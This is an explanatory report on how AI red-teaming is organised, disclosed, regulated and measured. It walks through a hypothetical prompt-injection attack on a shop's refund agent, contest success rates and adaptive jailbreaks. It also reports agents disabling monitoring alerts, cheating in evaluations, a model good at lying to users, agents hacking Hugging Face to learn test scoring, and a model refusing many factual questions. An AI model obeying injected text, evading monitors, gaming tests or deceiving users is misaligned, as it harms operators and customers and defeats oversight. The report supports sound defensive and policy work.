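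Repeat measurements would also partly work for AI red-teaming. A second team could rerun a sample of attacks on a saved copy of the same model, much as a technician in Gujarat could return to the same chimney. Checking another team's interpretation of staff interviews or training records would be harder, because competent assessors may disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI could introduce repeat tests and a common fund under their existing agreements with evaluators. Random assignment would be more demanding, since each company would have to reveal its secrets to a team it had not chosen.

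## Who must act on the findings, and to whom they answer

A red team can be fully independent without its findings leading to any changes. Gujarat's auditors sent their readings to a regulator that could penalise a plant for exceeding the limit, but most AI red teams report to the company whose product they tested. That company usually decides alone whether to fix a flaw, delay a release or tell anyone else.

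### The path of one finding

Suppose the security firm that the shop hired finds a new way to trick the refund agent. A tester claims a refund for a broken kettle and attaches a photo with faint text in one corner stating that a supervisor has approved the payment. The agent then pays the refund.

The firm's contract obliges it to report the flaw, but a customer who stumbled on it could say nothing and keep the money. A useful report also lets somebody else repeat the attack. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that, besides the model's name, they need to know its version, the product through which the tester reached it and the tester's location. Most reporting forms either have a field only for the name or leave the other details to an open text box. Without those details, the model's supplier might try the photo on a newer version, find that the attack fails and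 close the case.

Somebody then has to triage the report, or decide how urgent it is. At the shop, the security manager does this. The shop rates one improper refund as medium severity, but a trick that anyone could copy as high. The model's supplier may disagree, or may not accept the report at all. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability reporting programme. If nobody triages the report, fraudsters have time to find the same trick. The danger is greatest when the finder has already published the attack, yet Longpre and colleagues found that only two organisations ask about this on their forms. These are Google and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

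AI systems are harder to fix than ordinary software. The shop's engineer could stop the agent from reading text in photos, and the supplier could train the model to ignore such text, but neither change would end prompt injection. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which compares AI red teaming with red teaming in computer security, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note that a small code change fixes many software flaws, whereas many well-known AI flaws have no known fix. They recommend treating an unfixable flaw as a class and recording each working attack within it separately.

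The shop would then have two entries. The engineer could close the first, for the photo trick, within the agreed 14 days. The second, for an agent that obeys text in customers' material, would stay open under the name of a manager who accepts the remaining risk. If the engineer does nothing, the testers can complain, but only the shop's management can order the repair.

The testers, not the engineer, should decide whether the repair works. They would try handwriting, another language and a scanned receipt. If the shop ends the testers' contract when the first report arrives, a filter that catches only faint grey text may be mistaken for a solution.

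A director of the shop then decides whether the agent goes live, or stays live. If nobody makes that decision, the agent normally launches on the planned date with the flaw in it. Sinha and colleagues list the duties that the host, meaning the organisation under test, and the red team owe each other:

| Host | Red team |
|---|---|
| Sets the scope, threats and desired results in written rules of engagement | Contributes its experience and follows the rules |
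| Gives testers reasonable legal protection | Acts in good faith and within the agreed limits |
| Sets a disclosure policy and allows publication after a grace period | Reports flaws according to that policy |
| Settles who will notify others whom the flaw affects, and keeps the testers informed | Notifies them if that is its job, or follows up if it is not |

These duties would prevent many disputes, but none requires the host to delay a release. The paper does say elsewhere that the host should work with the red team to develop and carry out repairs.

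The last step is publication. Researchers who report a flaw usually keep the details secret for an agreed period, commonly 90 days, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. When that period ends, the researcher may publish even if nobody has repaired the flaw, so this is the only step where a company's silence has an automatic consequence. The firm that the shop hired has less leverage because its contract may let the shop keep the report private permanently, which is a stricter limit than the redactions some embedded evaluators accept.

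### When one flaw affects several companies

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before publishing it, on agreed terms. This is simplest when one company owns the faulty code, but the photo trick might involve the shop, the model's developer and every other business that uses the same model to read customers' messages.

Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said at a workshop in October 2024 that he had no standard rules about whom to tell of AI flaws and when, as he'd had in his earlier work as a penetration tester. It was unclear whether to notify only a model's developer or also the companies that had built products on it, according to Freedom to Tinker.

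An attack that works on one developer's model may also work on a competitor's. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a method for extracting a model's training data. The researchers who found it told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented this.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Eight of these organisations coordinate with others after receiving a report, nine allow public disclosure and only three accept anonymous reports. The forms range from seven to 53 fields. They found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when those competitors' models could have the same flaw.

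A researcher who got the photo trick to work on three developers' models would therefore have to report it three times. If one developer announced a fix after a month, attackers would learn what to try on the other two models. A coordinator could prevent this by getting all three developers to agree on one date for announcing their fixes.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to make such coordination easier. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, though a detailed report can fill 30. The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can keep this file or send it to several developers, security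 agencies and databases at once. If the report names a model, the system suggests its developer as a recipient. Majumdar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement with subscriptions, in which Meta, for instance, would automatically receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models.

FLARE-AI's design reflects advice from 49 experts in 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. But nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It can send a report of the photo trick to three security teams on the same day, but each company still decides whether to act. Sending details of an unrepaired flaw to more people also raises the risk of a leak, though FLARE-AI reduces one part of that risk by not storing reports centrally.

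Sinha and colleagues oppose separate disclosure centres for AI because attackers will exploit the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it. Several of them work at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT, so they have some stake in the existing arrangements. The practical disagreement is small, however, because FLARE-AI's makers developed it with CERT's help and it is compatible with CERT's process.

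Deadlines are harder to set. Sinha and colleagues suggest that flaws without a known fix may need to stay secret for longer, especially in open models, which a developer cannot recall. But a longer period also reduces the pressure on a company that could do more. A disclosure policy could set separate dates for acknowledging the report, adding temporary protection and publishing the details. The shop could introduce a cap on refunds within a day, even if the supplier needed six months to improve the model.

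### Safe harbour for outside testers

A researcher who tries the photo trick without permission takes a personal risk. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of this work. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. Replacing suspended accounts without refunds can soon cost hundreds of dollars. Researchers also feared lawsuits under US laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works.

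A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues drafted two versions for companies to adopt together:

- **Legal:** the company will not sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It treats their work as authorised and waives any contrary terms of service. If someone else sues them, it will make known that they acted in good faith.
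- **Technical:** the company will make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. It offers independent review of requests for access and a transparent appeal against suspension, and it restores accounts that it suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers stay within scope, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users. If they come across private data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

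The value of these promises depends on who judges whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgement for themselves, so a researcher with an embarrassing finding could not be sure of protection. Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers hear appeals afterwards.

A company could object that fraudsters would call themselves researchers. The proposal deals with this fairly well in court, because someone who kept an improper refund would clearly have broken the rules. Telling the two apart is harder during an attack, because the supplier's monitoring software detects only a suspicious photo. Advance approval is therefore more practical for large tests, and appeals better suit people who find something by chance.

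Even a generous safe harbour covers only civil claims by the company that grants it, not criminal prosecution. This limit matters most for tests involving child sexual abuse material, and few of the 12 reporting systems explain how to report such material lawfully. Company policies have also changed since 2024. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the authors still found its scope ambiguous.

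### What current commitments require

Safe harbour protects the person who finds a flaw, while other commitments concern what the developer must do. The table compares five of these developer commitments, of which three are voluntary and one is still a proposal.

| Commitment | Testing | Outside testers | Publication | Repair | If a company does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No legal duty | Promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal penalty |
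| Paris call, November 2026 | Promise to assess misuse and loss of control | Promise to help independent experts evaluate models | Promise to publish known risks and non-sensitive results | Promise of a way to shut systems down | No penalty announced |
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models | Required, including adversarial testing | Not required | Not required for test results | Developers must mitigate systemic risks | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
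| EU Code of Practice | Detailed procedures | Expected, with exceptions | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | No release unless the developer judges the risks acceptable | Signing is voluntary, but the Act still applies |
| Australia's proposal, November 2026 | Companies would have to identify serious risks | Companies would have to allow independent evaluation | Safety frameworks | Companies would have to manage serious risks | "Significant penalties", not yet specified |

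The Paris call is the broadest of the voluntary texts. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). That could make results easier to compare, though much will depend on who decides which results are sensitive. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

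BetaKit reports that the leaders of six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, backed the call. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The French presidency's announcement set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The EU AI Act is the only binding law in the table. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must test these models adversarially, document the tests, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents to the regulator. One way to show compliance is to follow the Code of Practice, which calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.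 The second exception could apply often while the field has so few specialists.

The Code also has each developer decide in advance which risks it will accept. This is closer to a binding release decision than anything in the accord, because a company that ignored its own limits would have to explain why to a regulator. But two developers could set different limits and release equally risky models.

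Australia announced its plan after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new regulator would enforce six duties, including rapid notification of incidents. The government has not published draft legislation, a start date or a definition of the companies covered. A duty to admit evaluators would achieve little if the company could still limit their visit to four days, so the rules on access will matter as much as the duty.

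US states have focused on auditors. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Auditors need not run new attacks. They could find an unrepaired flaw if they had to follow a sample of findings from report to retest, but not if they only confirmed that the company had a testing policy.

Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models, and the models' developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, but a certifier could withdraw it from a model that no longer met its requirements. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. It would not require developers to test, publish or repair anything, but it could make an auditor's approval more trustworthy.

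None of these measures would require the shop to repair its refund agent, because they mainly cover companies that develop advanced models. The shop answers to its customers under ordinary consumer and privacy law. Its contract with the model's supplier could still require the supplier to respond to reports within a fixed time, and allow the shop to end the contract if the supplier did not.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

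The voluntary texts have a precedent in the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024.

They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. A company scored a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed in 76 per cent of cases, and the whole team resolved the rest. The team attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

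The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13. For red teaming alone, the average was 35 per cent. Seven companies had evidence of internal red teaming and eight of external red teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered all the risks the commitment listed. The average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example through bounties, was 34 per cent.

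These figures measure public evidence of compliance, which may differ from what companies did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company that tested carefully in private would score zero. Private compliance is a less likely explanation for low scores on bug bounties, because people need to know about a reward to respond to it. Wang and colleagues also gave no credit for unsupported claims. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty program but did not say that the program covered its AI systems.

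Some of the study's scores are uncertain. It gives the average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, only because Palantir scores zero in the first and full marks in the second.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the top six, with an average score of 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since it earned some companies a point for sharing information about risks. But the members are among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports and more reason to expect scrutiny. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the Forum improved its members' conduct.

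None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company repaired the flaws its red team found, because companies did not clearly promise repairs in the 2023 text. A company could therefore have received full marks for red teaming without repairing any of them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would prove that a company had fulfilled them and require companies to publish it. For red teaming, that evidence could include the number of serious findings, how many the company repaired and how many repairs passed a retest.

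### California's suit against OpenAI

A court may examine what a company did even if breaking a commitment carries no penalty. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

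IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two legal claims. California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it lacks adequate safeguards and exposes companies, government bodies and ordinary users to dangers that its benefits do not justify.

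The state is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the "80 known incidents" Bonta mentions as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a much larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

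IBTimes UK explains that the complaint takes the figure of 80 from what OpenAI told Bonta's staff about losing control of agents in tests. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's complaint uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing its statement that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later report that more capable models are harder to supervise.

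### Should following a standard protect a company?

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges that two tugs lost in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By that reasoning, OpenAI could not clear itself just by showing that other AI labs have the same problem.

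Supporters of stronger legal protection want companies to know in advance what they must do. Developers have less reason to pay for compliance if they could follow the best available standard and still lose a lawsuit. SB 813's original defence would have given companies a financial reason to accept outside checks without forcing them to. It might also have helped small developers, which are less able to afford years of litigation. In the Paris call, governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, partly to give companies legal certainty.

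Opponents can object that the victim would be the one harmed by a weak standard. Suppose the model's supplier passes a certified test that contains no photos, and a year later the photo trick makes the refund agent reveal a customer's address to a violent former partner. If certification blocked the customer's claim, she would have no remedy against the supplier, the company best placed to prevent the harm, and the supplier would have less reason to look for attacks outside the test. The objection is stronger if developers helped write the test.

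The effect would also depend on the legal claim. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit that includes both negligence and strict liability. Following a good standard helps to show reasonable care, which is relevant to negligence. Strict liability does not normally depend on care, so a statutory defence would change the outcome much more there. California's case includes a claim that the public was misled about safety, which no testing standard should excuse.

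No red-teaming standard has a proven pass mark yet, so treating compliance as evidence of care that a victim could rebut seems better than granting immunity. A company would have a strong defence if it followed a current standard, fixed the problems found in testing and kept records, but not if it passed the test and ignored an engineer's warning about the photo trick.

Reports of flaws may deserve more protection than the conduct that caused them. If everything a company discloses can become evidence against it, its lawyers will advise it to investigate less and write less down. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended expanding "limited use" protections. When a company volunteers information about an incident, these protections restrict when regulators can use it in enforcement action against the company. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not mention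 the protections, though the government has separately agreed to explore expanding them.

Such a rule should not protect a company that reports a flaw but does not fix it. The regulator could still act on evidence from other sources and set a deadline for the repair. It would also have to distinguish voluntary reports from compelled ones. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, so at least some of what the company told the state may not have been voluntary.

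## Whether shared frameworks have made systems safer

Shared red-teaming frameworks make AI systems safer only if four conditions are met. Testers using them must find flaws that companies would otherwise miss. The companies must fix those flaws, and the fixes must still work when attackers try something new. The test results must also predict how the system behaves in real use.

The benefit of finding more flaws can shrink at each later step, from repairing them to preventing losses. Suppose 20 tricks work on the shop's refund agent. The shop's own tests would find eight of them, and tests under a shared framework would find 12. If the shop repairs three quarters of what it finds, and two thirds of the repairs hold, the framework lets it stop six tricks instead of four. If fraudsters would never have used the extra two, the shop loses as much money as it would have with its own tests.

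### Finding flaws in public contests

The 2023 DEF CON competition tested what a chatbot would write. Later contests have targeted agents that can also spend money or change files, so those contests are more relevant to the shop.

One of the largest red-teaming competitions ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a website owned by Gray Swan, the security firm whose benchmarks appear in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. UK AISI sponsored it alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios in which contestants tried to make an agent break its operator's rules, for example by leaking another patient's medical records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Every model failed on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted.

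In the contest, attacks succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions when contestants typed to the agent directly, but in 27.1 per cent when they hid instructions in material the agent read, such as a web page or a log. A shop that tested its refund agent only through the chat window would probably record a much lower attack success rate than one that also sent emails with hidden instructions.

A second contest followed in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37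 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Overall, about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded in the first contest and 3.2 per cent in the second. The second contest used newer models, different scenarios and a stricter definition of success, so the similar rates do not show that agents failed to improve.

In the second contest, successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The rise should have slowed if contestants had been running out of flaws, but the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so one flaw could produce many successes. One contestant's template, with minor changes, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. The total is therefore better evidence of how easily people can exploit these models than of how many separate flaws the models have.

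Contests like these are a cheap way to get many attacks. The first offered $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 for each successful attack, though this leaves out staff and computing costs. Neither paper compares the contestants' findings with what the developers' own testers already knew. A crowd of 2,000 probably finds things that a team of 50 misses, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

The second contest has become a series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on the agent software that customers use. Organisers could use regular rounds to see whether agents are improving if they kept some scenarios between rounds, but Dziemian and colleagues planned to design new ones each time.

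### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies switched off some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run. They published the results on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Anthropic's or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful plans, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In some long conversations, models first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions.

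OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following an operator's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions, which avoided many false answers but made them less useful.

The exercise had no shared framework, and one could fix several of its problems. Anthropic's software was built for Claude and handled tools in a way that OpenAI's models were not used to, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of transcripts. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that people had devised to defeat OpenAI's models, so Claude's good score was partly to be expected. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected its automated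 judge's mistakes. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that more standardised test software would make future exercises easier.

The results are mixed evidence that outsiders find more flaws. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that its own tests had also shown the strength of its reasoning models. It also said that Anthropic had tested some unusual subjects, such as whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders. The exercise therefore mostly confirmed OpenAI's own findings, but confirmation by a competitor is useful to people who would not take OpenAI's word for it.

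Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its test materials for anyone to use.

A year later, the companies considered testing each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had discussed a legally binding agreement. Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) reported that each company would get access to the other's commercial models and promise not to retain the other's data. UDN's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* noted that the plan excluded unreleased models and that it was unclear whether the companies had completed the deal.

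Leaving out unreleased models would be a serious gap, since models can do harm before release. Fladgate describes a proposal by Elon Musk for competing labs to test one another's models before release. The promise not to keep data could also be a problem if it covered transcripts, since nobody could later check whether a judge had scored them correctly.

### Whether companies fix what testers find

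There is much less evidence on whether developers fix the weaknesses that testing finds. After the second Gray Swan contest, the organisers gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open models, and gave UK AISI and CAISI the full set. Dziemian and colleagues do not report what the developers did with the attacks.

Newer models sometimes do better on old attacks. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because contestants had developed some of the attacks on it. There were at most 369 of these (nine for each of 41 scenarios). Even if all of them worked, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be about 36 per cent without them, so Gemini 3 Pro does seem to resist these attacks better. Nothing in the paper links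 the improvement to the contest.

The 2025 cross-testing has the same problem. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was substantially better on sycophancy and misuse, two of the weaknesses that Anthropic had found. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests ended, so it had probably done much of the work before the tests. Anthropic found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, which it tested after the exercise. Each company assessed its own model's improvement. A retest by the other company would have been better evidence.

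Shared rules could help companies decide what to repair first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. If two companies rate the same jailbreak differently, the one that rates it as critical will probably fix it sooner than the one that rates it as minor. A common scale might reduce such differences, but the method is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on repairs.

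### Whether repairs hold

The most encouraging figures come from UK AISI, which measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one attack that works on many kinds of harmful request. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On biological misuse, experts needed about ten minutes to break the earlier system with a flaw that was already public, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later one.

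AISI says attacks have become harder because of additional safety training, better monitoring and more effort by companies to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. This is some evidence that repairs can make attacks harder, but AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That generalizes too much from two systems. AISI does not say that the same company made both, and it found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. Progress also varies by type of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and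 about ten minutes on other harms.

A much less encouraging study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), examined 12 published methods for protecting language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had let almost no attacks through in their inventors' tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used attacks adapted to each defence, and most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Two that had let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones. People also beat the defences in a contest with more than 500 participants.

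These results are compatible with AISI's because the two teams asked different questions. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power, while AISI measured how much expert time it took. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, whereas the companies in AISI's tests combined several. Together, the results suggest that no known defence stops a determined attacker but that good ones can make an attack require much more effort. This would deter a casual fraudster at the shop more than a criminal group with weeks to work on it.

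The study also shows how shared test data can mislead. Many researchers had tested their defences on the same published sets of old attacks, which those defences blocked well. A framework that supplied only a fixed set of attacks would have certified most of the 12 defences. The habit has continued, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) observes that adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents is still limited in scope.

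Companies can also fail to block attacks that everyone knows about. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, on each of four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the results were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
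| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The two zeros show that these attacks failed, but they do not rule out that others would work. In February 2026, AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The four results still indicate that access to the same information was not enough to protect every company's models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, and the techniques FAR.AI used were public. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood the attacks, but Google's did not. AISI likewise attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences and which models it chooses to protect. Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a minimum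 standard that defines attacks any leading model should withstand. A buyer could use it to reject the weakest models, though FAR.AI warns that passing does not make a model secure.

### From test results to real use

A test predicts how a system will behave in real use only if the system behaves the same way during the test, and Apollo Research warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

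Models can pick up clues about where they are running. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent it had placed in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It could easily have worked out that it was not at an ordinary company, though this does not prove that it would have behaved differently elsewhere.

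A model's suspicion of manipulation can change the result of even a simple test. In the 2025 cross-testing, OpenAI instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to answer "Haha, nice try!" unless a user entered the right password. An attacker's message then claimed that the model was in test mode. Sonnet 4 treated the conversation as manipulation and ignored the attacker, but it also failed to give the reply the operator had specified. A judge checking only for leaked passwords would count this as a success, even though a customer service tool that behaved this way would be ignoring its operator's instructions.

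Cheating can distort results in the other direction. AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reads the answer in a misplaced file gets credit for breaking into a network without having done so, and its score would exaggerate its hacking ability. The cheating might still be a warning about how the model would behave when deployed.

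The settings that testers choose also change what they find. In the government institutes' joint tests in ten languages, for example, the verdict could depend on whether a model or a person judged the responses. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed its measured ability and how quickly the field seemed to be advancing. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks after the second Gray Swan contest, they worked 30 per cent of the time on Kimi K2 when it could reason before answering and 35 per cent when it could not. The organisers had switched reasoning off for most models during the contest, though customers may well leave it on.

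AI models beat AISI's hardest hacking test sooner than the institute predicted. AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took no more than about 15 hours, and the typical cost was $168.

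Either Astra model might do better or worse against a real company than it did in AISI's test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. But a larger budget or a skilled human partner could have improved the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but advised companies to reassess their risks.

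Dziemian and colleagues give a similar warning about their own success rates. Unlike most real attackers, their contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the rates are best read as upper limits for single-message attacks. If the shop received ten equally good attacks a day and 0.5 per cent worked, it would pay out about once every 20 days. To test that estimate, the shop would have to compare it with its actual losses. None of the contests or exercises described here made such a comparison.

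### OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had released earlier that month. Fladgate reported that the new version was good at lying to users in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company had to balance a model's persistence at a task against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions.

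Test results clearly stopped this release, but OpenAI set the threshold itself. No shared standard had a pass mark for lying or unauthorised behaviour, and Fladgate mentions no outside test. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had disclosed days earlier that its agents had got into US government websites, and the White House was about to meet the heads of the AI companies. The test results gave OpenAI its reason to cancel, but it might have decided differently on the same results under less pressure.

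By 1 December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had produced another version within about two months. Outsiders cannot tell whether it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, or by how much, unless OpenAI publishes the tests and the threshold. A shared standard could require companies to publish both, even if each company still set its own thresholds.

But that same month, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model. The institute could not require the test because testing is voluntary in Britain.

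### When the tests themselves cause harm

Testing can also make people less safe. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored, which would mean the test gave them a reason to attack a real company.

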